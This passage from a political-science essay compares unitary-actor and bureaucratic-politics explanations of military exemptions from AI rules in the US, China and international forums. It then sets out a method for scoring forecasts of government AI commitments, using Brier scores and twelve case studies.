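The Pentagon has restricted its own weapons, which suggests that militaries want more than freedom of action. In November 2012, before most governments had any policy on AI, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The Pentagon must design its weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces start using them.

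The directive doesn't ban any weapon outright. Some systems don't need the senior review, including human-supervised ones that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The Pentagon decides what counts as an appropriate level of judgment.

A unitary-actor model can easily explain the rules in the Pentagon's directive. Any state wants weapons that don't attack its own troops, whatever its rivals do, so the directive gives up little that a rival could exploit. An agency-level explanation is that the Pentagon wanted to write its own limits before Congress or a treaty conference wrote stricter ones. Both explanations could be true, and the directive's text doesn't show how much each one mattered.

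Directive 3000.09 suggests a better version of the hypothesis that militaries want freedom of action. Militaries may accept limits that they can interpret and waive themselves, but resist limits that others enforce. The limits they control should also be easier to keep, because the agency that carries them out wanted them. The directive lasted through Trump's first term, and the Biden administration kept its main requirements when revising it in January 2023.

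A month later, the State Department announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states eventually endorsed it, but China did not. The declaration is not binding, and much of it resembles what the Pentagon already required of itself. The State Department therefore got the kind of agreement that foreign ministries are supposed to like without requiring much change from the military.

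The first version, in February 2023, also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed that November left this out. The military may have wanted the change to protect its most important weapons, but an ally whose endorsement Washington wanted could equally have asked for it.

US rules on the government's own use of AI provide a more precise test. Under both Biden and Trump, the White House's main rules for agencies have not covered national security systems, a category that by law excludes routine administrative software such as payroll and personnel programs. A Pentagon targeting program is therefore exempt, but a Pentagon payroll program is not exempt on this ground. A state worried about rivals would draw the line roughly here, whereas a powerful agency that wanted to avoid oversight would presumably try to get its payroll exempted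 too.

Biden's 2024 rules did give the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies one broader exemption, from the requirement that agencies publish an annual list of their uses of AI. It covered even ordinary office uses, which suggests institutional influence. But a foreign government might also learn something useful from a full list of the Pentagon's uses, even if most were routine.

### The dispute with Anthropic

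Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon fought hard against these limits and wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, although its spokesman said it was not interested in either use.

Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's demands by the late-February deadline. Trump then ordered all agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

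Anthropic's limits were terms in a company's contract, not AI safety commitments by the state, but they can help show whether an agency objects to a rule's substance or to who controls it. If the Pentagon's and OpenAI's accounts are accurate, the Pentagon could accept the substance of the limits but would not let a supplier decide what they covered. That would match the way it treats its own directive. But both parties had an interest in making the outcome look reasonable, and the wording of the two contracts may have differed in ways that mattered.

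A state without rival agencies could also object to such limits, because a supplier that can refuse service in the middle of a war is a military weakness. This explains the argument over weapons well, but it works less well for domestic surveillance, since no rival country gains much if the Pentagon promises a company not to spy on Americans. Trump also intervened, and he wanted the same thing as Hegseth, so we can't tell from the dispute whether the Pentagon would have won without him.

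Trump's position was clearer in June. On June 8, six days after Trump signed the order on testing frontier models, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* on a directive that called for deeper partnerships with AI companies. The directive also told agencies to protect frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries.

The order and the memorandum are consistent with each other if a state fears both cyberattacks at home and China's armed forces. They also suited the Defense Department, whose National Security Agency had a leading part in the tests. But there is no public evidence that the department asked for the memorandum, and the president already wanted rapid adoption and didn't need persuading.

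### China's civilian rules stop before the army

China's AI rules rarely need a military exemption. The 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, cover only services offered to the public, so they don't apply to an army that builds a model for its own use. Civilian agencies also write the rules. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) mentions the armed forces in its survey of policymakers only as members of a high-level group that coordinates science and education policy.

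China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The internet regulator has no authority over them, so it could not have regulated their AI. The military's absence from the rules is therefore poor evidence that it used a veto, since it may never have had to object.

China's diplomats often discuss military AI abroad. Qiao-Franco and van Beek count China among the first countries to call for responsible use of AI weapons at the UN. In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a conference in Geneva. There and in later statements, it urged countries to use AI peacefully and leave no country behind. Chinese ambassadors have also made thinly veiled accusations that the United States seeks "absolute military superiority".

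China's armed forces, meanwhile, have been building uncrewed weapons. Xi's report to the Party congress in October 2022 called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities, and the military displayed drones and other uncrewed vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. This doesn't by itself show that the foreign ministry wants restraint and the military doesn't.

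China's earlier proposals suggest otherwise. In 2018, its delegation in Geneva supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its position paper defined them very narrowly. A weapon had to be lethal, operate with no human involvement from start to finish, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban without asking its army to cancel anything. The diplomats' statements and the weapons programs, which are both under Xi's authority, may therefore be parts of one policy.

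### Summits and votes

Agreements about military AI can't exempt the armed forces altogether, so if militaries have a veto, we would expect these agreements to be weak or the states with the strongest armies to stay out. The main test has been the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The table combines RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) with two records of votes in the UN General Assembly, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

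| Text | United States | China | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | More than 50 endorsed |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | More than 60 endorsed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2024 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Abstained | 3 against, 15 abstaining |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |
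| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Abstained | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 45 endorsed |

The last figure comes from the list of signatories in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), and the list has grown since the summit. Only 35 of the 85 states that attended signed at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. They accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. They also agreed to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", so even a declaration on military AI lets states withhold this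 information on security grounds.

The change of president best explains the American reversal. The Pentagon was just as powerful in 2025 as in 2024, and China was still the main rival, but Trump's officials distrusted international rules on AI in general. In September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. A forecaster who knew this could have predicted the votes without knowing the military's views.

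China's retreat from the summits is harder to explain. China endorsed the first document but not the second, under the same leader and chain of command. Relations with Washington don't obviously explain the change, since Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons in Lima only two months after the Seoul summit.

The vote on nuclear command divided states by whether they had nuclear weapons. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. France and Britain voted no, as did Russia and North Korea, whose governments and civil-military relations have little in common with theirs. A year earlier, the United States and China had both affirmed human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire command, control and communications systems, which covers much more than the decision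 to launch.

In November 2026, a review conference in Geneva considered binding rules on autonomous weapons, after seven countries had proposed starting negotiations. The conference works by consensus, so every government there is a veto player, and Tsebelis's argument predicts little change from the status quo. Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that after a week, delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without promising that it would be binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular, and the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* originally named Israel as an opponent too.

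### Would a united state do the same?

The best argument for the unitary-actor model is that very different governments keep exempting their armed forces. China has a Party army under one leader, the United States has a large defense department with allies in Congress, and the EU has 27 separate defense ministries. If bargaining among agencies produced the exemptions, one might expect more variation. But armies are influential in most countries, so the bureaucratic-politics model can also explain the similarity.

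Comparing supporters of a ban with opponents doesn't immediately show which model is right. Panama, which has no army, and New Zealand, which has a small one and no hostile neighbors, both wanted negotiations in Geneva. Each has a weak military and little to fear from rivals, so either model would have predicted its position. The useful cases are countries that have a weak military but threatening rivals, or a strong military but little to fear from rivals.

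Pakistan is a counterexample to the claim that strong militaries block limits on their weapons. Its army is probably the most powerful institution in the country, and it faces a larger rival in India. Yet Pakistan was one of the first states to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, in 2013, and it endorsed the A Coruña document. India abstained on the UN resolution in 2024. A unitary-actor model explains Pakistan's position well, because the side that expects to lose a technological race has the most to gain from stopping it.

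Cuba and Venezuela also have politically powerful armed forces and a much stronger adversary in the United States. Both co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Brazil's armed forces have a long history of involvement in politics but no close military rival, and Brazil was one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations.

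Fear of Russia may also have affected the votes. The 15 states that abstained in 2024 included Ukraine and five eastern EU members: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania. But Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any EU country, did not abstain. By 2025, only Poland among these six was still abstaining, although the Russian threat remained.

The resolutions were not binding, and an army that ignores a UN vote might resist a treaty with inspections. Pakistan's generals may support a ban partly because they don't expect one. Still, the pattern is some evidence against the claim that a military's power at home predicts what its government will accept. There would be a better test if Pakistan moved ahead of India in autonomous weapons. If Pakistan then stopped calling for a ban while the army's place in politics stayed the same, the rivalry with India would explain its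 position much better than the army's influence would.

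## How can a forecast from agency divisions be made and scored?

The prediction that Pakistan would stop supporting a ban if it moved ahead of India in autonomous weapons has no deadline or probability, so nobody can score it. Allison's forecasts about missile defense had much the same flaw. To make a forecast others can check, a forecaster has to decide beforehand what would count as being right, what evidence to use and which simpler methods to compare the forecast with.

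### From a question to a probability

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Define the outcome, the deadline and the source that will settle any doubt.
2. List the agencies that must agree to the commitment, pay for it or carry it out.
3. Score each agency's position, influence and attention, using only sources dated before the decision.
4. Record which agencies have a veto, with the evidence for it, and which agency would do the work.
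5. Write down a probability and the date.
6. Write down the probabilities that simpler methods give for the same question.
7. Score every forecast once the deadline passes.

Defining the outcome is hard. In the spring of 2026, the betting site Polymarket let traders bet on whether Trump would order a federal review of AI model releases by June 30. On June 2, he signed an order that invited companies to take part in a review. According to Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30* (2026), traders put the chance at about 60 percent on June 4, perhaps because they doubted that an invitation counted as ordering a review. A better question would be whether the Federal Register would publish, by June 30, a presidential order that lets officials test frontier models before release, even if companies don't have to cooperate.

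A forecaster scores each player's position, influence and attention, as defined in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011). Position is what the player is asking for in the negotiations, which may differ from what it most wants. Influence is how much it could persuade others if everyone tried as hard as they could. Attention, which Bueno de Mesquita calls salience, is its willingness to deal with the issue when it comes up.

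Two people should independently score the agencies on scales from 0 to 100, citing a dated source for every number and writing "unknown" where they have no source. If their scores differ, the forecaster can run the calculation with each set to see how much the forecast changes. The scores go out of date quickly, as the departures from Trump's White House in 2026 showed.

If no agency has a veto, a forecaster can roughly estimate how strict a text will be by averaging the agencies' positions, weighted by their influence and attention to the issue. This average doesn't predict whether the government will adopt a text at all. To estimate that, the forecaster can start from how often similar proposals have succeeded and lower the figure if an agency with a veto objects. To estimate whether a commitment will be kept, the forecaster can start from how often similar commitments have lasted, then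 adjust for whether the implementing agency wants the work and has done it before.

Three baselines are enough for most questions. The first, "no change", is that the government adopts nothing new and drops nothing old. The second, "the leader's stated view", is that it does what the leader last said in public. The third, "the state's interest", is that it does what someone would expect if they knew about the state's rivals and the dangers of AI but nothing about its agencies. A different person should write the third forecast, because someone who has just studied the agencies can't easily ignore what they learned.

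### How well have such forecasts done?

Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist, has published forecasts based on players' positions, influence and attention since the 1980s. His original model treats a decision as a series of contests between pairs of players. Each player compares what it expects from challenging the other's position with what it expects from leaving the other alone. If the other resists, the challenger's chance of winning depends on their relative power, including the support each expects from third parties.

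The CIA tested this model on forecasts made before the events. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, told the Hoover Institution that the model was accurate 90 percent of the time, and Bueno de Mesquita cites about the same figure for more than 1,700 cases. But a critic pointed out that in one of Feder's evaluations, the government analysts who supplied the model's data were also right about 90 percent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that the critic had left out a comparison from the same evaluation, in which the model was exactly right about 60 percent of the time and the analysts only half as often. He also conceded that most of these evaluations don't specify how accuracy was measured.

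The 90 percent figure means little unless we know how often a forecast of no change would have been right. The comparison with the analysts is more useful because the model had only their information. It suggests that experts can improve their forecasts by writing down who wants what and combining the answers with a fixed rule.

*The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson and colleagues, reports a more open contest, in which contributors applied competing models to 162 disputed issues in 66 European Commission proposals. Some models were based on the formal rules about who may propose or amend a text, and others on the assumption that governments settle most things by informal bargaining. The closing chapter, *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006), reports that the bargaining models did best as a group and the purely procedural ones worst.

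The weighted average, one of the simplest models, was the most accurate. Achen, who evaluated the models for the book, found that it did as well as or better than the more complex ones. Bueno de Mesquita's model did only a little better than the procedural models. It had matched its competitors in a smaller test in 1994, a result that Schneider and colleagues attributed to luck.

They think averages work well in the EU because governments expect to need each other's help later and so give something to everyone, even those they could outvote. They also found that alliances changed a great deal from issue to issue. A single dimension, such as more or less regulation, accounted for only a third of the variation in positions. A forecaster should therefore rescore each agency for each question instead of assuming it will take its usual side.

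Bueno de Mesquita had already objected, in *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, that the comparison mixed one-time contests with issues that the same governments faced repeatedly. By his later count, the EU already had a policy on 125 of the 162 issues, which made bargaining over them more cooperative than his model assumed. In 2011 he tested a new model that adds a fourth score, resolve, which measures how much a player prefers holding firm to reaching a deal. The table shows the errors, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, for nine EU issues on which he had resolve data.

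| Method | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Weighted average | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| New model, with everyone's resolve set to 50 | 16.0 | 22.2 |
| Original model | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Position of the median player | 20.0 | 29.4 |

The new model did best, but it was tested on only nine issues. Without real data on resolve, its mean error was almost twice that of the weighted average. Outsiders can seldom tell how determined a ministry is, so the weighted average is probably the safer choice for AI policy. The ranking of the more complex models isn't settled either. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledged that a newer model in *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, 2010) might outperform his own on EU decisions.

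The psychologist Philip Tetlock doubts that models of strategic behavior forecast well, and cites a Financial Times contest in which readers chose a number from 0 to 100, trying to match two-thirds of the average choice. If all the readers had reasoned perfectly and expected the others to do the same, they would have chosen 0, but the winning number was around 18. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, answers that the readers were trying to win a prize, and that a guess of 0 would have left them sharing it with many others. He thinks a forecasting method should beat the alternatives, predict outcomes nobody yet knows, and be something other people can learn to use. The CIA's forecasts meet the second standard better than the 2011 tests, which used past decisions.

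A model can also get the outcome right for the wrong reasons. *Bargaining in the European Union* (Arregui, Stokman and Thomson, 2004) noted that researchers had compared predicted outcomes with actual ones but had not checked whether the players changed their positions as predicted. Someone forecasting AI policy can check this by writing down which agencies the model predicts will give way, and on which issues, and then seeing whether they do.

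This record supports forecasts from agency divisions only indirectly. The players in the EU tests were governments and EU institutions, and the researchers took their positions as given, so the tests don't show whether quarrels among ministries predict a government's position. The models also predicted where on a scale a decision would fall, whereas most questions about AI commitments are about whether a government will adopt something or whether anyone will carry it out.

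### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

score = (p − o)²

Each forecast is scored as (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a forecast of 0.4 scores 0.36. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, so a method that averages more than 0.25 has done worse than a forecaster who knows nothing about the events.

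Forecasters score better on average when they report their uncertainty honestly. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. Reporting 0.7 gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 1 to look decisive gives a worse average of 0.30, because the forecast scores a full point in the 30 percent of cases in which the event doesn't happen.

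In the earlier example of ten promises, if the probabilities based on the agencies are correct, the forecaster who used them will average 0.15 and the one who gave every promise 70 percent will average 0.21. The information about agencies therefore improves the average score by 0.06. If every promise had a 70 percent chance regardless of the agencies, the forecaster who looked at them would have scored worse than the other.

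### The evening before the canceled signing

On May 20, 2026, a forecaster could have asked whether Trump would sign an order on testing frontier models the next day. Three news reports were public by midnight in Washington. *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount* (Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw, 2026) reported that sources expected a signing as soon as Thursday, after a month of work by Wiles, her deputy, Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios. *Trump set to sign AI cybersecurity directive as soon as Thursday* (Miami Herald, 2026) added that the White House had already sent invitations. Mitchell, in the Daily Signal, warned that officials disagreed on many points and that the order's substance and timing could still change.

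*Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) reported more about who had received details of the order, but it was timestamped 6:15 the next morning, so a strict forecaster would have to leave it out.

In the table, a position of 0 means no review of models, 50 means voluntary review and 100 means that companies need approval. The numbers for influence and attention are guesses.

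| Actor | Position | Influence | Attention | Evidence available on May 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House staff and the cyber director | 50 | 80 | 90 | Drafted the order |
| Intelligence agencies | 50 | 70 | 70 | Wanted a larger part in testing, with no known view on making it mandatory |
| Commerce | 50 | 40 | 80 | Already ran voluntary tests |
| Sacks and his industry allies | 30 | 50 | 80 | Resisted mandatory requirements |

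The weighted average is about 46, close to voluntary review. Doubling the influence of Sacks and his allies lowers it only to 43. This forecast would have been right about the content of the order, but the average can't predict the date. To predict that, a forecaster needed to know whether anyone could still stop the signing, and Sacks had given up his White House job in March.

The next table gives plausible probabilities for two questions about the same order, with the Brier scores after the event.

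| Method | What it implied on May 20 | Signing on May 21 | Score | Signing by June 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No order | 5% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Unitary actor | Mythos justified an order, but not on any particular day | 70% | 0.49 | 85% | 0.02 |
| Bureaucratic politics | The drafters had a text and no agency was known to have a veto | 90% | 0.81 | 95% | 0.00 |
| Leader dominance | Trump's staff had sent invitations, but he disliked regulation | 65% | 0.42 | 75% | 0.06 |

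The bureaucratic politics model has the worst score for May 21 and the best for June 30. A forecaster who chose the deadline after the event could make almost any model look good. The probabilities are also suspect because they were assigned after the event, and knowing that Trump canceled makes it easy to give his doubts more weight. They show how the scoring works but are not evidence for any of the models.

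### Will the alert channel have publicly named offices?

A forecast about the US–China alert channel avoids this problem, because as of December 5, 2026 nobody knows the answer. The question is whether, by June 30, 2027, both governments will have publicly named the offices that would send and receive warnings about AI incidents. Each government has to name its own office, in an official document or through an official who speaks on the record. Naming a negotiator such as Bessent doesn't count unless his department will handle the warnings.

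No agency in either country is known to oppose the channel, so the forecast records no veto. The implementing agencies are unknown, and several in each country could claim the job.

A forecaster who ignored the agencies might give the channel a 70 percent chance of being ready by the deadline, since both governments confirmed it at a summit and both have reason to want warnings after the summer's break-ins. If it is ready, Washington might have a 65 percent chance of naming its office. If Washington does so, Beijing might have a 65 percent chance of doing the same. Together these give

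0.70 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.30.

The uncertainty about who would do the work lowers the first two figures. A dispute over ownership could delay the channel, and Washington can't name an office that it hasn't chosen. With 55 and 50 percent in their place, the result is

0.55 × 0.50 × 0.65 ≈ 0.18.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if both offices are named | Score if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
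| The states' interests alone | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| The leaders' stated views alone | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Interests and leaders together | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Interests, leaders and agencies | 18% | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The forecast is therefore 18 percent. If the offices are still unnamed in July, the information about agencies will have improved the score from 0.09 to 0.03, but a forecast of no change will have scored slightly better.

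The estimate of the states' interests is uncertain. In May, Bessent said that an AI safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The newsletter also cites a Commerce analysis that put a leading Chinese model about eight months behind. By Bessent's reasoning, a shrinking lead would make Washington less willing to cooperate. The opposite seems to follow from the repeated game, since a state has less reason to refuse restraint once its rival has caught up. Because the direction of the effect is unclear, changes in the lead shouldn't move the forecast much.

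Other news should change the forecast. If a joint statement from the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December names contact points, the probability should rise well above half. If the trade truce lapses on January 10, the probability should fall below 10 percent. The report of Trump's task force, due around the end of January, may settle who in Washington is responsible. Setting these adjustments in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news later.

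A yes requires publicity as well as progress, because outsiders could not settle a question about secret offices. The answer would be no even if two secret offices exchanged warnings perfectly well.

### What can mislead a forecaster

Once people know how a decision turned out, they tend to see signs of it in earlier events. After the signing fell through, The Next Web wrote that infighting had paralyzed federal AI policy and that the order had been "months in the making". The evening before the planned ceremony, Freifeld and colleagues had described about a month of work. Trump soon signed a revised order, so a coder who relied on The Next Web's article would probably have overestimated the damage from the feud, although the article did mention that the order might return in a weaker form.

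Factions also use leaks to make their side look strong, and repetition can make one leak look like several. The phrase "knife fight" comes from *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku), which attributed it to one person. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) attributed it to the newspaper's "sources", and The Next Web to "people involved". A coder who counted articles would record three sources instead of one.

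Leaks can also be wrong about who will get the work. Mitchell's sources said on May 20 that the cyber director's office would have 60 days to write a framework. Two days later, The Washington Times (2026) described a draft that gave the main testing work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The sources may have seen an older draft, or someone may have wanted the cyber director's role to look settled. A coder can't tell which, but can give less weight to a claim that would help the source's own side.

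Many disputes never become public, especially in Beijing. Suppose that half of all commitments are contested, and that outsiders learn of 60 percent of the disputes in Washington but only 10 percent of those in Beijing. A commitment with no reported dispute then still has about a 29 percent chance of being contested in Washington and a 47 percent chance in Beijing. The lack of a reported dispute in Beijing is therefore almost no evidence that none exists, and the forecast should stay close to the baselines.

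A fair sample has to start with proposals, because a list of signed commitments leaves out the proposals that were never adopted. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported on a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for AI companies. Such a list would omit that draft. This omission can completely hide the effect of rivalry. Suppose a government considers ten contested proposals, adopts four and keeps three, and considers ten uncontested ones, adopts eight and keeps six. It keeps 75 percent of the adopted commitments in both groups, but only 30 percent of the contested proposals become lasting commitments, compared with 60 percent of the uncontested ones.

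A coder can also mistake a company's influence for an agency's. Before the planned signing, advocates for the tech industry told Freifeld and colleagues that they wanted Commerce's testing center to play a leading role, which Commerce also wanted. If the order had given Commerce that role, a coder might have credited the department with the companies' victory. The June order left the center out, so neither the industry advocates nor Commerce got what they wanted in the text. Commerce's later part in the reviews is still ambiguous because, as CSIS noted, most major developers already had agreements with the center, and they may simply have preferred testers they knew. A forecaster should list the main companies as separate actors and look for cases where they and the agency disagree.

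### Twelve cases

Someone who flipped a coin to answer 12 yes-or-no questions would get at least 8 right about 19 percent of the time:

(495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.19.

The numbers in parentheses are how many of the 4,096 possible sets of answers have exactly 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 right. A method that is right 70 percent of the time would get at least 8 right about 72 percent of the time. Getting at least 8 right is therefore some evidence for a method, but luck remains a serious possibility. We would need roughly 40 independent cases to have a good chance of distinguishing such a method from coin flipping.

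The twelve cases in the table provide even less information than you would expect from so few. In six of them, the models' predictions don't conflict. Several of the American cases also depended on the same president's dislike of regulation, so they aren't independent. And the predictions were made after the event, so the last column, which shows how much of the coding someone could have done beforehand, matters as much as the others.

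| Case | Unitary actor | Bureaucratic politics | Leader dominance | Outcome | Could someone have coded it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing order, planned for May 21, 2026 | An order, on no particular day | Signing goes ahead | Signing in doubt | Canceled, then revised and signed on June 2 | Mostly, but not Sacks's access to Trump |
| Reviews under that order | Continue while the danger lasts | Delayed by the fight over who leads | Weak, given Trump's views | Three companies' models reviewed by October, with little published | Partly, since Commerce's later role was not public |
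| Biden's AI order after January 2025 | Kept, since the dangers remained | Changes slowly | Revoked | Revoked on the first day | Yes, from the Republican platform |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2025 | Kept | Kept, with some loss of its founding ideas | Closed or redirected | Renamed and given new aims, but still testing | Partly |
| Nuclear-risk tests with Anthropic, 2025 | Continue | Continue | No clear prediction | Expanded | Mostly |
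| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | Softer, to catch up | Softer, with political controls kept | Softer after the Politburo's statement | Softer, with political controls kept | Partly, since the planners' new role was not public |
| China's national AI law | Delayed while China catches up | Delayed, because it would settle who controls what | Passed after Xi called for new laws in 2025 | No law a year after Xi's call | Hardly, since no blocking agency is known |
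| Germany's approval of the AI Act, 2024 | Approves | Approves, because the lead ministries want it | Approves once the chancellor's office steps in | Approved | Mostly |
| EU liability directive, 2025 | Dropped to help industry | Blocked by lack of support in the Council | No prediction | Withdrawn | Partly, since the Council's indifference got little attention |
| EU high-risk rules, 2026 | Postponed | Postponed in a package with something for several sides | No prediction | Postponed, with a new ban added | Mostly, from published positions |
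| National security exclusion in the AI Act | Covers weapons but not domestic surveillance | Covers both | No prediction | Covers both | Hardly, because the minutes leaked later |
| US–China AI dialogue, 2026 | Talks, with no limits on models | Agreement, because no agency loses | Agreement when the leaders meet | Dialogue and alert channel agreed, with no limits on models | Partly, more easily for Washington than Beijing |
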